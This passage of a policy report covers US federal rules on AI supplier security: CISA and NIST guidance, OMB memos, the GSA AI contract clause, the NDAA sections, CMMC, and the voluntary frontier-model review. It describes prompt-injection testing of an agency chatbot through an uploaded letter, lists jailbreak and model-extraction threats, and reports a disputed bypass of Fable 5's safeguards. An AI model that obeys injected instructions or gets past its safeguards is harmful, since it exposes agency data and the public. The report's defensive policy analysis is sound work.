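The directive applies to contractors only through their contracts, so CISA told agencies to review those with companies that support or operate their systems, as the law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its matching rules for cloud services mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It has since moved the start date to this December and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027, after which it intends to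 revoke the certification of suppliers that do not comply. Suppliers must assume that an attacker can automate any exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. They may contain a flaw, for example by taking the system off the internet, instead of repairing it immediately.

### How NIST's AI guidance becomes binding

The security controls and patching deadlines were written for software in general. NIST has produced guidance specific to AI, but agencies are not required to follow it.

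NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It has four parts: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the use and its risks), measure (test) and manage (act on the results). In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays for AI. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from the 800-53 catalogue for a particular situation, and NIST planned separate ones for uses such as generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and resisting attacks that use AI.

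The Cyber AI Profile is probably not compulsory for agencies. The 2017 order made the Cybersecurity Framework compulsory for them, but a profile is only a suggested set of priorities within the framework.

An agency can make any of this binding on itself through its security plan. Suppose an overlay recommends giving an assistant only the tools that its task needs. The benefits agency writes into the plan that the chatbot may open only the file on the caseworker's screen and may not send email. The assessor can then test these limits, perhaps by uploading a letter that tells the chatbot to open another file. If the chatbot opens that file, the failure goes on the list of weaknesses, and the authorizing official has to explicitly accept that weakness or delay the launch. The agency can also apply the requirement to all its systems by writing it into its own security policy.

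An agency can remove a requirement it has imposed on itself, as long as staff record a reason. OMB could prevent this by requiring all civilian agencies to use a finished overlay. A contract similarly binds the supplier, which cannot drop a term without the agency's consent.

### What OMB requires in AI contracts

OMB memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, governs how agencies buy AI. It requires contract terms that stop a supplier from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. It also calls for protection against lock-in, such as the ability to take data to another supplier, and directs agencies to favour American AI. Its companion, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI.

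M-26-04, from December 11, 2025, covers the content of model outputs. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and sets two principles, which require the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), agencies must include compliance terms in every new solicitation for a large language model and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too.

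M-26-04 asks agencies to treat compliance as material to eligibility and payment, so a supplier that refuses to fix a problem can lose the contract for default. A supplier that knowingly lies about a material term can also face a fraud claim. Neither memorandum gives the same status to a model's resistance to hidden instructions. An agency that wants to be able to stop paying for an easily hijacked chatbot has to write that term into the contract itself.

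The neutrality rules have a side effect on security. A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose the controls it has added, including filters, fine-tuning and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before any user types. Those details help an agency understand what it is buying, but they would also help an attacker, so the agency needs to protect the disclosures as well as the case files.

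### GSA's clause, from first draft to force

Clause 552.239-7001, the most specific set of AI terms in civilian contracts, took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA released the first draft on March 6 as part of a planned update to the Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, as Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a second draft on June 17 and the final text on September 28.

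The first draft went far beyond data security. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have banned any AI component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. It would have given the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply, so refusals that came from training could have remained, but apparently not those that came from a company's usage policy. Accounts without such limits would also be more valuable to steal, and the draft addressed that risk only through general safeguards.

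According to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the June draft dropped the ban on refusals and limited the licence to the purposes of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe the other changes. In the table, LLM stands for large language model.

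| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | Purchases in which the LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise use of LLMs that US companies develop, manage and operate | Contractors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for a foreign government |
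| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" towards a truthful, nonpartisan system | A duty to ensure it, with a ban on building in partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Companies behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Four defined roles, each with its own companion clause | Terms pass to subcontractors that do listed AI tasks and handle government data |
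| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, even if only suspected | Report within 72 hours, including incidents at third parties | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected; matching FedRAMP or CISA reports can count |

The June draft was stricter on neutrality than the March draft, even though GSA had loosened most other terms. That partly explains why the June draft still drew more than 75 comments.

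The main dispute over GSA's revised AI clause was who should be responsible for a model that one company publishes and another puts into a product. Nvidia argued that the clause would shut out open models, because their publishers might never receive government data and could not meet duties meant for companies that did. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control. It also urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue a government-wide one. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported both positions.

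The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' trade group, told GSA that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial developer's staff from reviewing content. Developers may read flagged conversations to catch misuse, but an agency has good reason to keep outsiders from reading its case files. The March draft allowed such access only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and required a log of each instance.

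PSC (2026), the trade association of government services contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased start and changes to the duties on open-weight developers.

GSA met Nvidia's objection more fully than Palantir's. Under the final clause, the terms pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and terms about foreign origin or control need not pass to "fully open" models, whose weights, code and training data are all public. A model with public weights but private training data falls under a separate definition, "open-weight", according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The distinction makes some sense for security. A publisher that never sees government data cannot leak it, but it could hide a flaw in the weights, which outsiders are more likely to find if they can inspect the training data and code. It is less clear how much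 the exemption helps open-weight models.

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warned that companies building on another developer's model may have to meet the clause's requirements even though they depend on that developer for information about incidents and changes. This is awkward for the contractor, but relieving it of the requirements would be worse for the agency, which usually has no contract with the developer. The contractor at least chose the model and can bargain over what the developer must disclose.

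According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA's final clause bans training with government data unless the contract allows it, and requires that the data be kept separate from other customers' data and deleted when the contract ends. Data must stay on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services unless the contracting officer consents in writing, which makes FedRAMP a contract term as well as a programme rule. If an assistant works in several steps, the contractor must make a summary of the recorded steps available to the agency. If the assistant is hijacked, that record could show which files it opened, though the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

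The clause also covers usage records that reveal how the government works. The benefits agency's queries, taken together, might show which employers it was investigating, even if no single query did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test at GSA's July listening session. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that she greeted the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles" with that word. But contractors must still supply documents about those principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant.

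GSA's March draft of the clause asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep the old model available alongside a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15 days. It also required notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails. In June GSA asked instead for 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final clause still requires change notices, which helps fill the gap left by FedRAMP's categories, but notice alone does not give an agency time to test.

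As of December 5, 2026, the clause applies as a class deviation, an instruction that lets GSA's buyers depart from the published regulation before formal rulemaking. Under GSA's general rules for such deviations (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*), buyers must follow the new text, which stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA has promised a formal rule with another round of public comment. The clause is already mandatory in GSA solicitations issued since October 19. Contracting officers can add it to older contracts only if they offer the supplier something in return. GSA planned to add it to Schedule contracts through a November 6 update and mass modifications.

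The clause therefore applies if the benefits agency buys the chatbot through a GSA contract that includes it. If the agency runs its own competition, M-25-22 and M-26-04 still apply, but the 72-hour reporting deadline and the limits on where data may go would apply only if the agency put them in its own contract.

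## What binds AI suppliers in US defense and intelligence systems?

GSA's clause applies to the military only when a buying office orders through a GSA contract. Most military purchases follow the Pentagon's own rules, which are incomplete for AI. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to write security requirements for AI and put them into suppliers' contracts. A year later, AI suppliers still work mainly under older clauses, which protect the government's documents on contractors' computers but barely cover the models themselves. The Pentagon has meanwhile suspended much of the inspection programme that Congress wanted it to build on.

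### What Congress ordered in sections 1512 and 1513

Both sections are part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

Section 1512 governs the department's own conduct. It gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the list of threats that the policy must address. Some of them also concern civilian agencies, including prompt injection, data leakage and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The more technical threats include serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a model's file that runs when staff load it, and model extraction, in which an attacker asks a model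 a very large number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026, covering both AI that staff use without authorization and models from hostile countries.

Section 1513 is the section that applies to suppliers, and it requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any AI system the department acquires and its components, including the source code, model weights, training data, the developer's methods, and the software for testing its trustworthiness. The duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department.

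If the Army buys access to a frontier chatbot directly from its developer, the model's weights may well be the same ones that serve the developer's commercial customers, so a duty to guard them would help everyone who uses the model. If the Army instead buys through a cloud company that hosts another firm's model, section 1513 clearly applies to the cloud company, but the developer may have no agreement with the department. The contract rules would then have to pass the duties on to the developer, which raises the question Palantir put to GSA about responsibility for another company's model.

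The framework must address "all relevant aspects" of AI security, including insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, the exposure or theft of systems and data, continuous monitoring, and incident reporting. The section also calls for an evaluation of commercial monitoring products. Section 1512 mentions prompt injection and jailbreaks, but this section does not. The Pentagon could treat them as a form of tampering. If it doesn't, suppliers would have to protect their models from theft but not from these attacks.

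The requirements must be stricter where theft of a system, or tampering with it, would do more harm to national security or foreign policy. The most capable systems take priority because hostile hackers want them most. For these, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's own classified, military and intelligence systems. That could be demanding for a company whose product is open to the public, which might have to vet every employee who can reach the weights or disconnect the machines that hold them from the internet. The department could ask for less, because the protection only has to be "similar". As far as feasible, any extra requirements must also suit all the department's software, with special parts for highly capable AI where necessary.

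The framework does not bind suppliers until the secretary amends the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the federal purchasing rules, or takes "other similar action". The terms must fit the supplier's task, so a company that only stores model weights should face different duties from one that trains models.

In writing those terms, the secretary must weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefit. The section gives no method for this, and the secretary could favour either side. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favour speed, and cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thinks cybersecurity is one safety issue on which Congress and the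 Pentagon appear to agree, since Hegseth has made secure use part of the department's definition of responsible AI. Hegseth's memo also accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment", but those risks concern whether a model pursues the right goals, and someone could accept them and still want the model's weights kept secure. The Pentagon's handling of its existing security programme is probably a better guide to how it makes this trade-off.

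The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the requirements will reward vendors that build in security from the start. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's buying power to make the requirements a de facto standard outside defence too. Both effects depend on the Pentagon finishing the framework.

### What the Pentagon has delivered

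Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or for the contract rules. It requires a plan with timelines, milestones and funding, but the plan is part of the framework, so Congress gets the schedule only when it gets the framework. The only date it fixed was June 16, 2026, for a progress update to the defence committees.

As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of the framework, a contract rule based on it, or the status update. In July, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June date had passed. The department may have sent the update, since it goes to committees that need not publish it. It is also unclear whether the department has finished the section 1512 policy or delivered the August report.

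A narrower Pentagon instruction on AI coding tools took effect on September 8, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. When the department's offices develop proprietary software, they may use only AI services that have formal authorization and follow its guide to AI cybersecurity risk. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or use them to train models for outsiders, and it must let the department audit use of the service. The Pentagon can therefore already make AI security guidance a condition of purchase, though this instruction does so only for coding tools.

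In October the department gave contracting officers standard language on "unbiased AI", under which a supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. The language carries out OMB's M-26-04, which is only a week older than section 1513, and makes compliance a material term, as MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports. The neutrality language was easier to write because OMB had already written the principles. Contracting officers now have a standard clause on a model's political slant but no equivalent from section 1513 on the security of its weights.

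Section 1532 of the NDAA bars the department from using or buying models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1533 orders a standard method for assessing AI models, including their security. The method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a very powerful model that only a few specialists use.

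### CMMC and the suspension of outside assessments

Until the framework exists, a defence supplier's main security duties come from an older contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor that holds sensitive defence information must apply 110 controls from NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance.

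The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to check whether defense contractors meet cybersecurity requirements. It has three levels, which depend on the information the contractor handles. One kind is "controlled unclassified information", which is material the government wants protected although it is not secret, such as technical drawings of a weapon part.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Security requirements | Planned check | Position since July 13, 2026 |
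|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 basic safeguards | Self-assessment | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 controls | Outside assessor for many contracts, from November 10, 2026 | Self-assessment |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most sensitive programmes | The 110 controls and 24 more | Government assessors | Suspended as a contract condition |

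On July 13, 2026, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies and Under Secretary Michael Duffey suspended the second phase, which would have introduced outside assessments. In one memorandum, they ordered a 60-day review by a CMMC Reform Task Force. In another, they told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations as soon as possible and from existing contracts by the next option period or routine modification (Holland & Knight, 2026). A contractor whose contract already requires an outside assessment must comply until the contract changes.

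The underlying rules stay in force, including the 110 controls and the 72-hour reports. Contractors must still score themselves and post the result in a government database. A full score is 110, and a contractor loses one, three or five points for each control it lacks. A senior executive must affirm compliance every year. In July, programme managers could still require an outside assessment. A September 3 memo told contracting officers to remove such requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, so little of that discretion seems to remain.

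The Pentagon's main reason was cost. Davies's memo described the programme's burdens as "often prohibitive", especially for small firms. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the second phase would drive many businesses out of defence work, and puts small businesses' compliance costs at more than $7 billion. The Small Business Administration said more than 100,000 small businesses were affected, with individual costs approaching $600,000. If the two totals count the same firms, the average is about $70,000, so $600,000 is probably near the top of the range. A lower cost can still be crippling for a tiny firm. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on November 18 that he had been quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee.

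Lattie's quote covered preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass. The suspension removes the fee and some of the preparation, but the contract still requires the controls, so a firm that saves the whole sum has probably skipped required repairs. The Pentagon's cost figures therefore overstate what an honest contractor gains from the pause, unless its security was already good and it needed only the certificate.

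The task force asked contractors seven questions, including whether self-assessments, the method the department had just fallen back on, improve security in practice. Davies said in September that over half of the more than 1,100 responses received favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The responses are little evidence about security, because they reflect the opinions of companies that chose to write in, many of which would have paid for the assessments. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies conceded that it had not yet decided.

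The September 3 memo formalised the pause about a week before the 60 days ended. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force saw clearer marking of sensitive information as the best way to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. This seems sensible, because a supplier that cannot tell which drawings are sensitive has to protect all of them. The pause was still in place when the hearing was held.

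### How the remaining duties bite

A contractor that submits a false self-assessment risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties. The act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, and employees who report fraud can receive part of the money recovered. Holland & Knight argues that the pause increases this legal risk, because a contractor no longer gets a third party's record to show that its claims were reasonable.

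In November 2026 the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included storing defence information with a cloud provider that did not meet the required standard. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government identified no breach. The case shows that the duties can be enforced without CMMC, but that enforcement can be slow. The alleged failures began in January 2018, and an AI developer could replace its model many times in such a period.

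The same law applies to AI suppliers' claims about their products. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns against overstating a model's accuracy or implying that it was validated in conditions where it wasn't. A supplier that promised strong resistance to prompt injection without testing for it could also be exposed to liability. Promising nothing would be safer, so suppliers have a reason to keep their security claims vague until a contract demands specific ones.

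Large contractors can also keep requiring certificates from their subcontractors. Redspin, a company that assesses contractors for CMMC, surveyed firms in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% were still working toward certification or already had it, and that only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors. Redspin earns money from certification, and firms interested in certification were probably more likely to respond. The survey also ran soon after the pause was announced, when many companies had already paid for preparation, so the share pursuing certification could fall if the pause lasts.

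### An AI framework without its inspectors

The suspension does not cancel section 1513. The act requires the Pentagon to build on existing programmes "to the maximum extent feasible", and CMMC is only one of them. The department can still write the AI framework and put it into contracts, but for now it lacks a working system for checking compliance. The gap is widest at the strictest tier, which would correspond most naturally to CMMC's third level, where government assessors do the checking.

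Self-assessment is a weak substitute there. A small manufacturer can check whether it has switched on encryption, but a frontier developer cannot easily tell whether its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. A developer that gives a wrong answer in good faith breaks no law.

The Pentagon's cost argument is also weaker for these companies. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A $600,000 compliance bill, the high figure for small firms, would be 0.3% of a $200 million contract. Protecting weights from a hostile state would cost far more, but most of that expense would be for the protection itself rather than the inspection. The cost argument still applies to small firms that host or adapt a model, and section 1513's tailoring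 rule exists partly for them.

Davies's other criticism fits AI better. She objects that CMMC checks a contractor's security at one point in time, while threats keep changing. A certificate lasts three years, and a developer may release several generations of models before it expires. A CMMC reformed to use continuous monitoring might therefore suit the AI framework better.

Even the full CMMC would have left a large gap, because it protects information that the government gives to contractors or pays them to produce, and a commercial model's weights usually belong to the developer. A company could pass a Level 2 assessment of the network that holds Army documents while keeping its weights on a different, poorly secured one. Davies similarly complained that CMMC did not cover how to make a production line resilient. To carry out section 1513, the Pentagon has to extend the programme to suppliers'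 property as well as its own data, whatever it decides about outside assessors.

CMMC was also slow. It began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final nearly six years later, in the autumn of 2025. At that pace the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031. The Pentagon could go faster by starting with the few companies that build frontier models and inspecting them itself, since it still plans some government-led assessments during the pause.

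Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on September 29, 2026. The bill would cover suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report how they vet staff and protect model weights, recertify every 90 days, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any acute national security risk. The Pentagon would get more information but no inspectors, since the bill relies on the companies' own reports. It was in committee in October.

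Congress is also working on the defence act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require security standards for AI agents and help small firms pay for Level 2 certification. That help makes sense only if certification returns in some form. The House has passed its own version. The Senate failed to open debate in a 50–46 vote in July and still had not opened it by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

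### Classified systems after the June 12 memorandum

FISMA's civilian standards and CISA's directives do not govern national security systems. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers*, a memorandum President Trump signed on June 12, 2026, re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, which will set minimum requirements for all such systems and issue binding directives to their owners and operators. The director of the NSA becomes the national manager and can use the agency's technical staff to help defend the systems. Civilian agencies that run classified systems are supposed to get protection comparable to the Pentagon's.

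The committee's directives resemble CISA's, though the fact sheet promises "accountability" without naming a penalty and sets no requirements specific to AI. A week earlier, in the memorandum NSPM-11, Trump had ordered the same departments to bring in the most advanced models quickly.

The June 12 memorandum still matters for AI suppliers because section 1513 uses the protection of national security systems as the benchmark for its strictest tier. If the committee raises its minimum requirements, the Pentagon may have to raise its requirements for frontier developers too, or explain why the two sets of requirements are still similar.

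The memorandum covers only the government's systems. If the Army runs a copy of a commercial model on a classified network, the committee's directives protect that copy but not the same weights on the developer's own machines. A thief would therefore have reason to target the developer. More government copies may follow, since on October 27 the Pentagon ordered a study of how to bring commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will consider whether one security authorization could serve several military departments, much as FedRAMP does for civilian agencies.

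For the intelligence agencies, the fiscal 2026 act mostly requires internal policies, such as testing standards for common uses of AI and the removal of DeepSeek from their systems. Section 6601, which comes closest to addressing the theft of model weights, requires the NSA to write security guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The Pentagon could make that guidance binding on its suppliers through section 1513.

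## How does the US voluntary review of frontier models work, and what would replace it?

The NSA also has a role before any agency has contracted to use a commercial model. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA director responsible for deciding which new models are dangerous enough for the government to want to test them early. The developer can refuse. But on June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to force two models offline, and since then it has been hard to say how voluntary the review is.

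### The steps in section 3

Trump's order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework around it. The NSA director consults several officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, before setting the threshold at which a model is "covered". The published order includes no figure or example. The agencies must also maintain the benchmark, so the threshold will presumably move as models improve. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

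The test is probably secret for good reason. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just under the threshold, and the questions might reveal which attacks worry the government most. But the secrecy also prevents developers from working out for themselves whether their models are covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises companies whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect to have to ask.

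The framework first lets a developer ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. For example, a company that writes software for banks could use the model to find flaws in its own product before criminals had a comparable model. Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners".

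Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains the clause as an answer to companies' fear of compulsory vetting. However, the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any power that an agency already has under other laws.

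### What the 30 days cover

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), mistakenly count back from the public release. If a developer plans to give partners access on March 31, the government's access under the framework could start on March 1, even if the public release comes months later or never happens.

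As written, the partners' time is added to the 30 days, so a cooperative developer could wait well over a month before selling the model to everyone. If the 30 days ran to public release, the government and the partners would have to share them. It is unclear how the 30 days apply to a developer that skips the partner stage.

The review period isn't compulsory either. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer five days or none. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the White House as requiring the review window, though it also stresses that the framework is voluntary.

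### How agencies get covered models

Section 2 of the order told CISA to issue directives and guidance within 30 days that would, among other things, help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools. "Where appropriate", those tools include covered frontier models, the same models the government most wants to examine. The order's examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can rarely afford a large security team.

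This provision could help the benefits agency's security staff, who might use a covered model to search the agency's own software for flaws. It would do little for the caseworkers, because a chatbot that summarises claims is not a cybersecurity tool and the agency would still have to buy it in the ordinary way. Both uses would still need an authorization to operate.

Agencies that scan their software with such a model may find flaws in products that thousands of other organisations use. The order set up a clearinghouse to check these discoveries, prevent duplicate scans, and decide which patches should go out first. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 as "Gold Eagle" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

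### Why the 90-day draft failed

An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled a planned signing ceremony on May 21 because he was concerned that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. He signed the narrower order 12 days later.

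There is a security argument for the shorter period. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills by only a few months. If a new model were reserved for the government for 90 days, other defenders would lose about three of the months they have before attackers can download something similar. With a 30-day review, they would lose about one. This argument is weaker if attackers can misuse the closed model as soon as it goes on sale, because a longer review would then delay them too.

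### The models that went offline in June

Reports that the government withdrew models on national-security grounds in June and July 2026 concern two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model at the time, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. An agency whose assistant ran on either model would have lost it that evening, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

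The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays Sacks's account that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

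Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic added that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the demonstration. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had already worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. A 30-day review might well have missed the same weakness.

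Commerce acted under export control law, not Executive Order 14409. It can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a certain kind of export, effective immediately and without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

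The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

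It is harder to say whether a chatbot's answer is an export at all. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives the technology in that sense, but an ordinary user gets replies to questions without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

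Commerce could answer that access amounts to release, because a determined user can train a copy of the model on its replies. But the same rules exclude compiled software from their provisions on foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible, because the definition of "technology" might cover some dangerous answers, such as help with building attack tools. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention any category of answer. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access from abroad, which suggests that members doubted the existing law went that far.

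A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. On June 26, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Because the controls have been lifted, a court may never rule on the challenge.

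In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the broadcaster DW. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep its commitments. That possible consequence makes the commitments closer to a binding rule than anything in section 3.

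### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

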